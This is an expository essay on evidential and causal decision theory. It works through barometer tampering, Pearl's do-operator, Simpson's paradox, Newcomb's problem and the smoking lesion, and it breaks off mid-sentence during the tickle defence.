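# Evidential and causal decision-making when an action changes the reading that predicts the outcome

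## Seeing a reading and setting it: two decision rules and the idea of an intervention

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Its two most influential rules are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Under both, the agent picks the act with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rules differ in which probabilities they use. EDT uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act. CDT uses the probability each outcome would have if the agent brought the act about, leaving out anything the act merely reveals.

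The difference between what an act reveals and what it causes matters when an agent can change an indicator, a variable whose observed value helps predict an outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome. In the standard example, a high barometer reading predicts sunshine, so a person planning a picnic benefits from checking the dial but gains nothing by pushing the needle up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes a version of the case from Richard Jeffrey (1969), in which air pressure drops, the mercury column falls, and a storm soon follows. A theory that defines a cause as whatever regularly precedes its effect would count the falling mercury as a cause of the storm. Papineau (1978) stated the regularity between barometer and rain with the proviso that the barometer "hasn't been fiddled with". The proviso is needed because the past record that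 makes a barometer useful comes from instruments that nobody was pushing.

An agent who forgets the proviso follows what can be called the naive indicator rule, which is to bring about whichever reading has gone with good outcomes, regardless of how it came about. The rule is a mistake, but it often works because many indicators are also levers. A lever is a variable that changes the outcome when someone sets it from outside. For example, a high setting on a gas grill's knob predicts well-done meat, and turning the knob to high also cooks the meat. The naive indicator rule is not the same as EDT, and the next section covers whether EDT ever leads an agent to tamper with a barometer.

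### The barometer as a graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The barometer's graph has only two arrows, one from the air pressure to the reading and one from the air pressure to the weather. Air pressure is a common cause of the reading and the weather, which statisticians call a confounder. It makes them correlated even though neither affects the other.

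Suppose that high and low pressure are equally likely and that the reading matches the pressure 90% of the time. Suppose the weather also follows the pressure 90% of the time, with sun after high pressure and rain after low, and that the instrument is equally likely to err whether or not the weather follows the pressure. The expected counts over 1,000 days are as follows.

| Pressure | Reading | Sunny days | Rainy days |
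|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 405 | 45 |
| high | low | 45 | 5 |
| low | high | 5 | 45 |
| low | low | 45 | 405 |

Conditioning means revising probabilities on learning that a variable has some value. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y given that X has turned out to be x, defined as the probability that Y and X = x both hold, divided by the probability that X = x. Gutmann (2025), in *Actions and their Effects*, a set of lectures at the University of Edinburgh, describes conditioning as filtering, which means keeping the cases that fit the observation, discarding the rest, and rescaling.

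Somebody who sees a high reading keeps 500 of the 1,000 days. Pressure was high on 450 of them, so the probability of high pressure has gone from 0.5 to 0.9. The sun shone on 410 of them, so the probability of sun is 0.82. The same figure comes from adding up the two ways to get sun after a high reading:

P(sun | reading high) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The first term covers days when the instrument was right about the pressure and the weather matched the pressure. The second covers days when the instrument was wrong and the weather did not match the pressure. Given a low reading, the probability of sun is 0.18.

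The barometer reading predicts the weather only because it indicates the pressure. Among days with high pressure, the sun shone on 405 of the 450 days with a high reading and 45 of the 50 days with a low reading, a fraction of 0.9 in both cases. Anyone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the weather by looking at the barometer. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this relation screening off in a book published in 1956, after his death. X screens off Y from Z when Y gives no further information about Z once X is known, so here the pressure screens off the reading from the weather. Reichenbach used such patterns to tell spurious correlations from causal ones.

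### The two rules, and a case where they agree

Conditional probabilities let us write the two rules as short formulas. In both, u(o) is how much the agent values an outcome o, and the sums run over all possible outcomes of an act a.

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

The only difference is the "do", which can be read for now as "if the agent brings it about that". The letters V and U come from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in getting the agent what it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the terms "auspiciousness" and "efficacy" for the two.

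They usually coincide, as an example from the same entry shows. A student reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. The reasoning is wrong because studying changes how likely he is to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing is worth 10, the effort of studying is worth −1, and the chance of passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.4 if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and not studying has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4. If studying and passing are linked only because studying helps, these numbers are right for both EDT and CDT, because studying is evidence of passing exactly to the extent that it helps him pass. A cause shared by the act and the outcome would upset this agreement, as the smoking lesion case shows later.

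One event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads on the next toss is more probable, since the coin may be weighted that way, but the first toss does not affect the second. Conditional probability reflects this link even though it is not causal. The encyclopedia entry concludes that an agent should favor efficacy over evidence wherever the two conflict. This is the causal theorist's position, and philosophers such as Arif Ahmed defend EDT against it.

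### Setting a value from outside

The "do" in the second formula denotes an intervention. In *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) distinguish intervening, which changes the system, from conditioning, which only narrows attention to some of the cases. The simplest intervention, called an atomic intervention, sets one variable to a fixed value from outside, deletes every arrow into that variable, and leaves the rest of the graph alone. It is written do(X = x), a notation that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

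To calculate what an atomic intervention does, begin with the system as it runs when nobody interferes. The probability of any full combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, and each factor gives the probability of that variable given its direct causes. For the barometer:

P(pressure, reading, weather) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(weather | pressure)

The top left entry of the table is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, or 405 days in 1,000. Now somebody forces the needle to "high". The middle factor described how the reading came to depend on the pressure, and that process no longer operates, so delete it. Then fix the reading at "high", which gives every combination with a low reading a probability of zero. For the combinations with a high reading this leaves

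P(pressure, weather | do(reading = high)) = P(pressure) × P(weather | pressure)

and the chance of sun follows by adding up over the two states of the pressure:

P(sun | do(reading = high)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Seeing "high" raises the probability of sun from 50% to 82%, but setting the needle to "high" or "low" leaves it at 50%. If sun is worth 1 and rain 0, pushing the needle either way has a causal expected value of 0.5, so a person who minds the effort should leave it alone.

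Pearl's general rule for any number of variables has the same form. Write x₁ to xₙ for the values of the variables and paᵢ for the values of the direct causes (the "parents") of the i-th. If the intervention sets the j-th variable, then

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(xⱼ)) = the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every i except j

for combinations that contain the chosen value of xⱼ, and zero for all others. This is the truncated product. The University of Oxford's *Causal graphical models*, a set of course notes, gives it together with its graphical twin: on the diagram, remove the arrows that point into the variable. The two operations come to the same thing because each factor in the product is the numerical counterpart of the arrows into one variable. The arrow from pressure to reading stands for the fact that the reading's factor mentions the pressure. Strike out the factor, and nothing in the formula ties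 the reading to the pressure any longer. The arrow from pressure to weather belongs to a different factor, and it stays.

The Oxford notes also write the rule as a division, so the effect of setting a variable can be calculated from data in which it was only seen. The rule divides each entry in the ordinary distribution by the factor for the variable being set. In the barometer table, the 405 sunny days with high pressure and a high reading become 405 / 0.9 = 450, and the 5 sunny days with low pressure and a high reading become 5 / 0.1 = 50. The total is again 500 sunny days in 1,000. The division gives extra weight to the days when the instrument erred, because a needle held at "high" by hand reads high on every low-pressure day.

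Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, applies the rule to a garden. The season influences whether the sprinkler is on and whether it rains, either one wets the grass, and wet grass is slippery. The full product has five factors. Turning the sprinkler on by hand removes the factor that tied it to the season and leaves the other four unchanged. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but the person who turned it on can infer neither from having done so. Their action can affect only what is downstream of the sprinkler, which is whether the grass is wet and how slippery it is.

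The method assumes that an act changes one mechanism and leaves the others working. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call this having no side effects, and give the example of a patient forced to take a drug against religious objections, who may recover differently from one who was simply assigned it. Heckerman and Shachter (1995) give a better illustration in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, in which a man is given a large sum of money and told it is stolen. If he does not care how he gets rich, the gift is an atomic intervention on his wealth. If he is a more typical person, it is not, because the gift affects his happiness directly as well as through his wealth. Moving a barometer needle with a finger easily meets the assumption, at least where the weather is concerned, but many interventions on people do not.

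Some acts also do not cut every incoming arrow. If a person nudges the needle up by one notch, whatever it shows, the reading is biased but still depends on the pressure, so it is still evidence about the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls such acts soft interventions. Its example is an experiment that gives some parolees regular cash payments, which raise their income, though it still depends on jobs, savings and family.

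An equivalent way to write an atomic intervention keeps all the arrows and adds a variable to the graph, a hand that is either idle or sets the needle, with an arrow from the hand to the reading. While the hand is idle, the reading follows the pressure. When the hand sets "high", the reading is high with probability 1 whatever the pressure. Heckerman and Shachter describe Pearl's interventions in this form, with the values "set" and "idle", and lecture slides from Linköping University show the two forms side by side. Ordinary conditioning on the hand being set to "high" gives a probability of 0.5 for sun, the same as the truncated product. The figure of 0.82 is the probability of sun for someone who knows that the needle is high and assumes that the hand was idle.

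### When the indicator is also a lever

We now replace the barometer with a thermostat. Its dial is at "high" half the time and at "low" the other half. The heating follows the dial 90% of the time, and the warmth of the room follows the heating 90% of the time. The arrows run from dial to heating and from heating to warmth, and nothing in the graph influences the dial.

Someone who walks in and sees the dial at "high" should expect a warm room with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If someone turns the dial to "high", the truncated product leaves out the dial's own factor, the fifty-fifty chance of its position. No arrow leads into the dial, so there is none to remove. The two remaining factors give the same sum, so the probability of a warm room is 0.82 whether the person sees the dial at "high" or sets it there. Turning the dial to "low" would lower that probability to 0.18.

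The thermostat's table of 1,000 days matches the barometer's in every cell, with "dial" in place of "reading", "heating" in place of "pressure" and "warm" in place of "sunny". Yet turning the dial would heat the room, while moving the barometer's needle would not change the weather. More data of the same kind would not show which instrument a record came from. The encyclopedia's entry on causal models states that, in general, a chain through a middle variable and a fork out of it imply the same pattern of dependence, so they can't be distinguished by probabilities alone. Pearl makes the point with only two variables. An arrow from fire to smoke and an arrow from smoke to fire can represent exactly the same probabilities, yet putting out the fire stops the smoke and clearing the smoke does not stop the fire.

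Extra knowledge can settle the direction of an arrow. It helps to know which variable came first, and for continuous quantities, certain assumptions about the shape of the relationships are enough. Here the variables are two-valued and no such assumptions are made, so the remaining option is to experiment. An experimenter could set the dial, or the needle, by coin toss for a few weeks and see whether the outcome changes with it. A randomised trial does this with a drug, replacing whatever used to decide who takes it with a coin toss.

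Many real variables fall between the barometer and the thermostat, because they have both causes and effects. Gutmann's lectures include a well-known set of hospital figures, collected in 1986, on two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%), and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%). On these figures alone, a patient gets better news if she learns that she will have the less invasive procedure. But surgeons tended to use open surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat. Open surgery had the higher success rate both for small stones (93% to 87%) and for large ones (73% to 69%).

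To find out what would happen if the hospital gave everyone the same treatment, we delete the factor that ties treatment to stone size and average each treatment's success rates over the sizes found among all 700 patients, 51% small and 49% large. This gives 0.931 × 0.510 + 0.730 × 0.490 = 0.833 for open surgery and 0.867 × 0.510 + 0.688 × 0.490 = 0.779 for the other procedure. Open surgery now has the higher rate, although the raw percentages favored the other procedure. Treatment affects recovery, but it also indicates how bad the stone was, and in the raw percentages the second relationship outweighs the first. Gutmann explains the difference by the paths that link the two variables. Conditioning on treatment includes both the causal path from treatment to recovery and the "backdoor" path, which runs from treatment back to stone size and then to recovery. Setting the treatment leaves only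 the causal path. A doctor who has already measured the stone has closed the backdoor path, so she can read the success rates for that size straight from the table.

### Where the tools came from

Graphs of cause and effect go back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues trace the theory of interventions from a 1960 paper by Strotz and Wold, through their own 1993 book with Scheines, *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, to the general theory, which needs no assumptions about the form of the equations. The book's Manipulation Theorem extends the truncated product to interventions that leave some incoming arrows in place. Pearl developed the "do" notation and a set of rules for calculating with it when some common causes are hidden.

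Heckerman and Shachter objected that atomic interventions cannot be the starting point for defining causes, because one has to know already what causes what to say whether an act is atomic, as the stolen money shows. They started from decisions instead. In the simplest case, a decision is a cause of some variable if the agent believes that the variable could turn out differently for different choices. They call the weather "unresponsive" to the decision about the needle because, in every possible state of the world, it is the same whichever way the agent chooses. Claims about causes then depend on which decisions are available. They suggest that a person's sex may count as a cause of breast cancer relative to genetic surgery at conception, but may not relative to an operation at birth. More recently, Halpern and Piermont showed in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* that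 if someone's preferences among interventions obey certain axioms, an observer can infer from those preferences the person's beliefs about what causes what.

CDT predates its formulation with "do" and does not depend on it. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed that an agent should weigh outcomes by the probability of conditionals of the form "if I did this, that would happen". Brian Skyrms's 1980 version avoids such conditionals. It separates the factors the agent can influence from those the agent cannot, calculates the act's expected value for each state of the factors the agent cannot influence, and averages the results, weighted by the probability of each state. In the needle example, the pressure is the factor outside the agent's influence, and the average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same answer as the truncated product.

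Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that an act be treated as an intervention in a causal graph. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, they thought that everyone should compute expected value with ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT does, and that evidential and causal decision theorists don't really disagree about norms. Their approach depends heavily on whether the agent believes, while deciding, that its own act is an intervention.

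## The tampered barometer: does evidential decision theory recommend it?

A standard objection to deciding by ordinary conditional probability is that it would have people tamper with their instruments. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, gives three examples: patients would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely, people would manipulate barometers to reduce the chance of storms, and doctors would recommend a drug to men and to women but not to a patient of undisclosed gender.

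In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, which dates from 1994, Pearl (2013) sets out the barometer case more fully. One person reports observing a reading of x, and another reports setting the barometer to x. Anyone who conditions on the event "the barometer reading is x" for both reports will revise their opinion about a coming storm by the same amount, although nobody thinks the reports are equally informative.

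Under EDT, an agent conditions on its act. A high reading is a state of the barometer, not an act, and it can come about in more than one way. So whether EDT recommends tampering depends on the probabilities once the act is modeled as a separate variable from the reading.

### Giving the press its own variable

In the previous section, we added a hand to the barometer's graph as a separate variable. We now replace the hand with a button that forces the reading to "high". We assume for now that the agent's reasons for pressing the button have nothing to do with the air pressure, so no arrow runs from the pressure to the button.

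While nobody presses, a high reading is nine times as likely under high pressure as under low. After a press, the reading is high with probability 1 whatever the pressure. The ratio drops from 9 to 1, and the reading carries no information:

P(high pressure | reading high, pressed) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

The pressure is back at even odds, so P(sun | reading high, pressed) = 0.5. A press guarantees a high reading, so someone who knows about the press learns nothing more from the dial, and P(sun | pressed) is also 0.5.

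| Basis of the calculation | Chance of high pressure | Chance of sun |
|---|---|---|
| the reading is high and nobody pressed | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| the reading is high and the agent pressed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| do(reading = high) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows agree because a press, like the setting of the hand, is an ordinary event that stands in for the "do". The agent needs such a stand-in because, as Vassend (2022) points out in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, do(reading = high) is not itself an event in the original set of possibilities. Pearl showed that the rows agree however likely the press was beforehand.

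Let sun be worth 1, rain 0, and the effort of pressing the button −0.01. For an EDT agent, pressing has an expected value of 0.49. Not pressing has an expected value of 0.5, because the reading is equally likely to be high, in which case the probability of sun is 0.82, or low, in which case it is 0.18. The EDT agent doesn't press the button, and neither does the CDT agent.

Looking first and pressing afterwards doesn't help either. Suppose the agent sees a low reading, which puts the chance of sun at 0.18, and then presses. The barometer now reads high, but only because the agent pressed, so the new reading is not evidence about the weather. The low reading came from the air pressure and is still evidence, so the chance of sun stays at 0.18.

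An agent following the naive indicator rule would put the probability at 0.82, applying a figure from days when nobody touched the barometer to a day when somebody did. EDT does not permit this, because it requires the agent to condition on everything it knows, including who moved the needle. An agent with no record of having moved the needle could still make this mistake, even if it conditioned correctly on the rest of its information. A later section describes learning algorithms in that position.

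### The drug and the doctor

The same reasoning applies to Pearl's drug example. As with the kidney-stone figures in the previous section, a drug that does better among men and better among women can do worse in the pooled records if gender influenced who took it. But when a doctor prescribes without knowing the patient's gender, gender doesn't influence her choice. For her, the chance of recovery given "I prescribe this" is the average of the men's rate and the women's rate, weighted by how common each is among her patients, and the drug has the higher average.

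Pearl's charge fails for the barometer, but his example of the doctor's visit is harder and needs a separate answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in 1,000 are seriously ill, and that 80 of the ill and 90 of the well go to the doctor. Then 80 of the 170 who go are ill (47%), against 20 of the 830 who stay at home (2.4%). There is no separate button to add here, because going to the doctor is itself the act, and illness is one of its causes. But someone who knows how he feels may already have the information that links illness to going, in which case he learns nothing more about his health from deciding to go. The next section, on the smoking lesion, covers whether this reply always works.

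Vassend distinguishes "naive EDT", which takes conditional probabilities uncritically from the data, from "sophisticated EDT", which also conditions on whatever confounds the act and the outcome. The naive indicator rule is cruder than either because it does not condition on an act.

Vassend also argues that even sophisticated EDT gets some easy cases right for the wrong reason. If your computer works most of the time and you know nothing about computers, you should leave it alone, because leaving it alone changes nothing and meddling will probably make it worse. Vassend shows that these two claims cannot both hold under EDT. In the barometer case, suppose the agent only wants the reading to match the pressure. The chance of a match is 0.9 if the agent leaves the button alone and 0.5 if it presses. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to press or not, its overall probability of a match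 is the average, 0.7. Leaving the button alone then raises that probability to 0.9, though intuitively it should not change it.

An evidential decision theorist can reply that the agent still makes the right choice. This seems a good reply whenever the agent has numbers to compare. Vassend's objection is stronger for people like the computer owner, who have no precise probabilities and can reach the verdict only through the reason for it.

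### Meek and Glymour's diagnosis

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Meek and Glymour argued that much of the debate between evidential and causal decision theory depends on the difference between conditioning on an event E and conditioning on an event I, where I is an action to bring about E. In the barometer case, E is the high reading and I is the press. The probability of sun is 0.82 given E and 0.5 given I.

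Their main target was Newcomb's problem, the case the two camps have fought over most. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose she is right 95% of the time. Conditional on taking only the opaque box, the agent expects 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000. Conditional on taking both, it expects 0.05 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $51,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box. CDT recommends taking both, because the $1,000,000 is already there or not, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

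On Meek and Glymour's account, ordinary conditional probabilities can favor either choice in Newcomb's problem, depending on what the agent believes about its own decision. If the agent regards the decision as an intervention, meaning that its source lies outside the factors the predictor studied, then the decision is no evidence about the prediction, and the probabilities favor taking both boxes. They favor taking one box if the agent thinks the decision comes from those factors. The philosopher Reuben Stern goes further in *Decision and Intervention*, arguing that some agents in Newcomb's problem should regard themselves as intervening, others should regard this as impossible, and still others should be unsure, depending on how the predictor succeeds.

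People don't argue about the button in this way, because it is easy to believe that pressing it has nothing to do with the weather and much harder to believe that a choice has nothing to do with a usually accurate prediction of it.

### Objections to treating choices as interventions

Schwarz has three objections to the proposal. One is that an agent may have a real choice even when no intervention is available. In a causal model, an intervention on an act requires a cause of the act that is independent of the other causes in the model. There is no such independent cause in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent's dispositions fully determine its choice and the predictor errs only because she has imperfect access to those dispositions. A robot could easily be in this situation, and it would still have to decide.

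Another objection is that the agent may not control the independent cause, if there is one. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the muscles sometimes make a person reach for one box. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense because they break the link between disposition and act. But it would be odd to evaluate one-boxing by asking what to expect given a muscle spasm.

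The remaining objection, which Schwarz credits to Stern, can be put in terms of the button. An agent does not know which of two towns it lives in, and thinks them equally likely. In one, the chance of sun is 0.9 and the chance that the agent presses is also 0.9. In the other, both chances are 0.1. Within each town, pressing and sun are independent, and the agent knows that pressing has no effect on the weather. Before it acts, its probability of sun is 0.5. But a press is evidence that it lives in the sunny town, with probability 0.9, so

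P(sun | pressed) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

This is the same calculation that gave 0.82 for an untouched high reading, with the town in place of the pressure. Evidential decision theory now recommends tampering with the barometer. An EDT agent with these beliefs would pay to press the button, although it is certain that the press is an intervention and has no effect on the weather.

Stern's *The Chances of Choices* gives a similar example that involves no choice. You are in New Orleans and have read two forecasters. One gives a 0.8 chance of rain in New Orleans and a 0.8 chance of bad air in Shanghai. The other gives 0.4 for each. You trust them equally, so your initial probability of bad air in Shanghai is 0.6. Then you see rain. The gloomier forecaster is now twice as credible as the other, and your probability of bad air in Shanghai should rise to about 0.67. It rises because the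 rain is evidence about which forecaster to believe, not because you have changed your mind about whether rain in New Orleans affects the air in Shanghai.

One repair is to stop the act from counting as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Stern's earlier proposal, interventionist decision theory, does this by averaging an intervention's expected value over the causal hypotheses, using the weights the agent had before acting. In the town example, the result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whether or not the agent presses. Schwarz observed that the theory is more or less the causal decision theory of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, and at first concluded that interventions were no longer needed.

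Schwarz, in *IDT again*, partly took this back after talking to Stern. To get two-boxing without interventions, one would have to treat "the money is there" and "the box is empty" as two causal hypotheses, each of which makes the contents of the box certain whatever the prediction was. But then the arrow from prediction to contents is redundant, and the usual axioms for causal graphs rule out redundant arrows. If there is instead a single hypothesis, an agent who is confident that the predictor foresaw its choice can hardly treat that choice as an independent cause. Schwarz came to doubt that causal models can supply a decision theory that never recommends acting on a mere correlation.

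Stern's more recent repair, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, keeps the ordinary formula and restricts what counts as a genuine choice. It requires "chance transparency", which means the agent must be certain of its chances of choosing each way. If the agent knows that its chance of pressing is 0.5 in both towns, a press is no evidence about the town, and the probability of sun stays at 0.5. This condition is plausible enough for the button, but it requires the agent to know its own tendencies well, which people are often bad at.

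Chance transparency does not cover foreknowledge. Suppose a trustworthy oracle tells the agent that today's reading will be high, and somebody offers a prize worth 0.1 for pressing the button. If the agent doesn't press, the high reading must have come from the instrument, and the chance of sun is 0.82. If it does press, the high reading is no evidence about the pressure, so the chance of sun is 0.5 and the total value with the prize is 0.6. The EDT agent turns down the prize to keep the high reading as evidence of sun, while the CDT agent takes it because pressing doesn't change the pressure. Treating the press as an intervention doesn't change this result, because the oracle has revealed the reading, which is downstream of both the press and the pressure.

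Stern's own example is a pregnant woman who has learned that her baby will be underweight. The cause may be a genetic condition or smoking. Smoking is the less dangerous explanation, so taking it up would be good news but would not help. For such cases Stern suggests a stronger condition, "chance indifference", which requires every option in a genuine choice to have the same chance. He pairs it with a rule that the agent should treat the foretold fact as though someone had set it from outside. In the oracle case, this returns the chance of sun to 0.5 whatever the agent chooses, so the agent takes the prize. However, under chance indifference a person whose upbringing or character inclines them one way no longer makes a genuine choice, and Stern concedes that some readers will find this too strict.

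### Actions as labels

The statistician Philip Dawid avoids much of this by giving the act no probability. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid 2020), an action is a label that picks out one probability distribution over what may follow. Someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache needs only two distributions for how long the headache will last, one for taking the aspirin and one for not taking it, and should choose the action whose distribution they prefer.

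The agent can leave the barometer alone or press its button. If the agent leaves it alone, high and low readings are equally common and correlate with the weather, and the chance of sun is 0.5. If the agent presses the button, the reading is always high, but the chance of sun is still 0.5. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer pressing.

All the records, however, come from days under the first label, so the agent needs an assumption to carry them over to the second. The simplest is that the outcome depends on the indicator in the same way however the indicator got its value. Dawid warns that this is often hard to justify. It holds for the thermostat of the previous section but fails for the barometer. The naive indicator rule makes Dawid's simplest assumption about every indicator, without checking whether it holds. For the barometer, the agent can still carry over how often the pressure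 is high and how the weather depends on the pressure.

Pearl complained about action labels as early as 1994. A distribution for action A and another for action B don't determine the distribution for doing both, so someone would have to write down every combination in advance. A causal graph avoids this because each action overrides one mechanism and leaves the rest in place. Pearl also thought it clumsy to give every possible act its own variable. An engineer looking for a fault in a circuit would need a variable for each component she might replace, even though the circuit diagram already implies what each replacement would do.

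Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, added that the labels are redundant because the graph already contains the causal knowledge needed to attach them correctly. The analyst must know which way the arrows run, and the data alone may not show this, as with fire and smoke. Pearl had used such variables in the early 1990s but soon dropped them. He also objected that Dawid's framework leaves out questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a drug caused a particular patient's recovery.

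Dawid (2022) replied that Pearl had the order wrong. Pearl's starting graph is causal only because he takes for granted that each variable depends on its parents in the same way whether nature or an agent set them. This is an assumption about labels, and drawing the labels makes people examine it and lets an analyst leave out interventions that make no sense.

Both get 0.5 for the barometer. They disagree about which piece of knowledge comes first, and the button case doesn't settle that. But Dawid raised another doubt that does matter for action. He questioned whether replacing a variable's usual mechanism with a constant always models an intervention well, and asked for a justification in each case.

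### Partial cuts and unknown tampering

Suppose the button is faulty, and a press takes effect only half the time. Otherwise, the reading follows the pressure as usual. The expected counts for 1,000 days on which the agent presses are as follows:

| Button | Reading | Sunny days | Rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes effect | high | 250 | 250 |
| fails | high | 205 | 45 |
| fails | low | 45 | 205 |

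The reading is high on 750 days, and the sun shines on 455 of them. So after a press, the probability of sun given a high reading is 455 / 750, or about 0.61. This is between the 0.82 for an untouched barometer and the 0.5 for a forced one. It is closer to 0.5 because the button produces two thirds of the high readings. A low reading is as informative as it would be without a press, with a 0.18 probability of sun, because the barometer can read low only when the button has not worked.

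None of this gives the agent a reason to press. The sun shines on 500 of the 1,000 days, so P(sun | pressed) is still 0.5. The faulty button changes what the agent should conclude from the dial afterwards, and an agent that treated the reading as meaningless would be ignoring information.

The same table covers an agent who finds the dial at "high" and thinks there is an even chance that somebody has pressed a working button. The answer is again about 0.61. If the chance of tampering was t before the agent looked, and the tamperer takes no account of the weather, then

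P(sun | reading high) = (0.41 + 0.09t) / (0.5 + 0.5t)

A 10% chance of tampering lowers the figure from 0.82 to 0.76. In practice, then, an agent can treat tampering as a matter of probability and reason about it like any other uncertainty.

The problem is worse when the tamperer does respond to the weather. Suppose a hotel owner who wants guests to stay presses a working button on every low-pressure day and never on a high-pressure day. In 1,000 days the dial now reads high on 950, and the sun shines on 455 of those, or 48%, so a high reading is very slight evidence against sun. The dial reads low on only 50 days, all of them high-pressure days on which the instrument erred. The sun shines on 45 of those, so a low reading now predicts sun with 90% probability. Treating the owner's press as an atomic intervention would give 50% for a high reading and would miss the reversal in what a low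 reading predicts.

Many real acts resemble the faulty button or the hotel owner more than the ideal press. Patients do not always take the drugs their doctors prescribe. Pearl mentions squeezing or heating a barometer, but a gentle squeeze may be only a soft intervention. Doctors prescribe, governments regulate and people go for check-ups because of what they have seen or felt, so the system they act on also influences their acts. This need not mislead them. The hotel owner has already seen the pressure when he presses, so his press tells him nothing new about the weather. But if low pressure gave him an urge to press and he had no idea why, pressing would be evidence of rain, even to him.

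## When the wish to act is itself a symptom: the smoking lesion

The hotel owner learns nothing from his own press because he has already seen the pressure. But if something an agent has not seen influences both its choice and the outcome, the act is evidence about the outcome beyond anything the act causes. P(outcome | act) then differs from P(outcome | do(act)), and EDT and CDT can recommend different acts.

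The usual example is the smoking lesion, an imagined case in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern calls a world like this "Big Tobacco's Dream". Someone who would enjoy smoking but would hate to get cancer has to decide whether to start.

Suppose that 200 people in 1,000 have the lesion. Of these, 160 smoke, as do 200 of the other 800. Whether or not they smoke, 30% of people with the lesion and 5% of people without it get cancer. Then 58 of the 360 smokers get cancer (16.1%), against 42 of the 640 non-smokers (6.6%). If the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −100, EDT values smoking at 1 − 16.1 = −15.1 and abstaining at −6.6, so it recommends abstaining. CDT uses the overall cancer rate of 10% for both acts, which gives −9 for smoking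 and −10 for abstaining, so it recommends smoking.

Most people side with CDT here, since not smoking cannot remove a lesion. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses the case as a teaching example because it is relatively uncontroversial, unlike the related Newcomb's problem.

### The aching dog

Suppose a dog lives in the house with the barometer. The dog's joints tend to ache when the pressure is low, and the ache makes it want to press the button that forces the reading to "high". It presses the button with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.2 when the pressure is high. The graph now has an arrow from the pressure to the button. The expected counts over 1,000 days are as follows.

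| Pressure | The dog | Sunny days | Rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | presses | 90 | 10 |
| high | does not press | 360 | 40 |
| low | presses | 40 | 360 |
| low | does not press | 10 | 90 |

The dog presses the button on 500 days, and the sun shines on 130 of them, so P(sun | press) = 0.26. On the other 500 days, the sun shines on 370, so P(sun | no press) = 0.74. To find the effect of setting the act from outside, we delete the factor that makes pressing depend on the pressure. The pressure is then high half the time and the chance of sun is 0.5, whether or not the dog presses.

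If the dog follows the naive indicator rule, it presses the button, because high readings have gone with sun 82% of the time. EDT instead recommends not pressing, because pressing is bad news. Under CDT, pressing makes no difference.

CDT is indifferent between pressing and not pressing when pressing earns no reward, but adding a reward makes CDT and EDT recommend different actions. Let sun be worth 1, and suppose the dog gets a biscuit worth 0.1 whenever it presses. CDT values pressing at 0.6 and not pressing at 0.5, so under CDT the dog should press. EDT values pressing at 0.36 and not pressing at 0.74, so under EDT the dog should turn down any biscuit worth less than 0.48. Days without a press are sunnier on average, but they would have been just as sunny if the dog had pressed, and it would also have had a biscuit.

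### Feeling the ache

Some evidential decision theorists accept that the dog should take the biscuit, and argue that EDT gives the same answer once the dog uses all its evidence. The dog can already tell what the pressure is from how its joints feel, before it presses. This is the "tickle" defence, which Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed in the early 1980s. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) defines a tickle as a reliable signal of the underlying state.

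Suppose the dog aches on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days. It presses seven times in eight when it aches and one time in eight when it doesn't, and nothing else about the pressure affects its choice. These figures give the same 0.8 and 0.2 as before. The ache is now as accurate a guide to the pressure as the barometer is, so on an aching day

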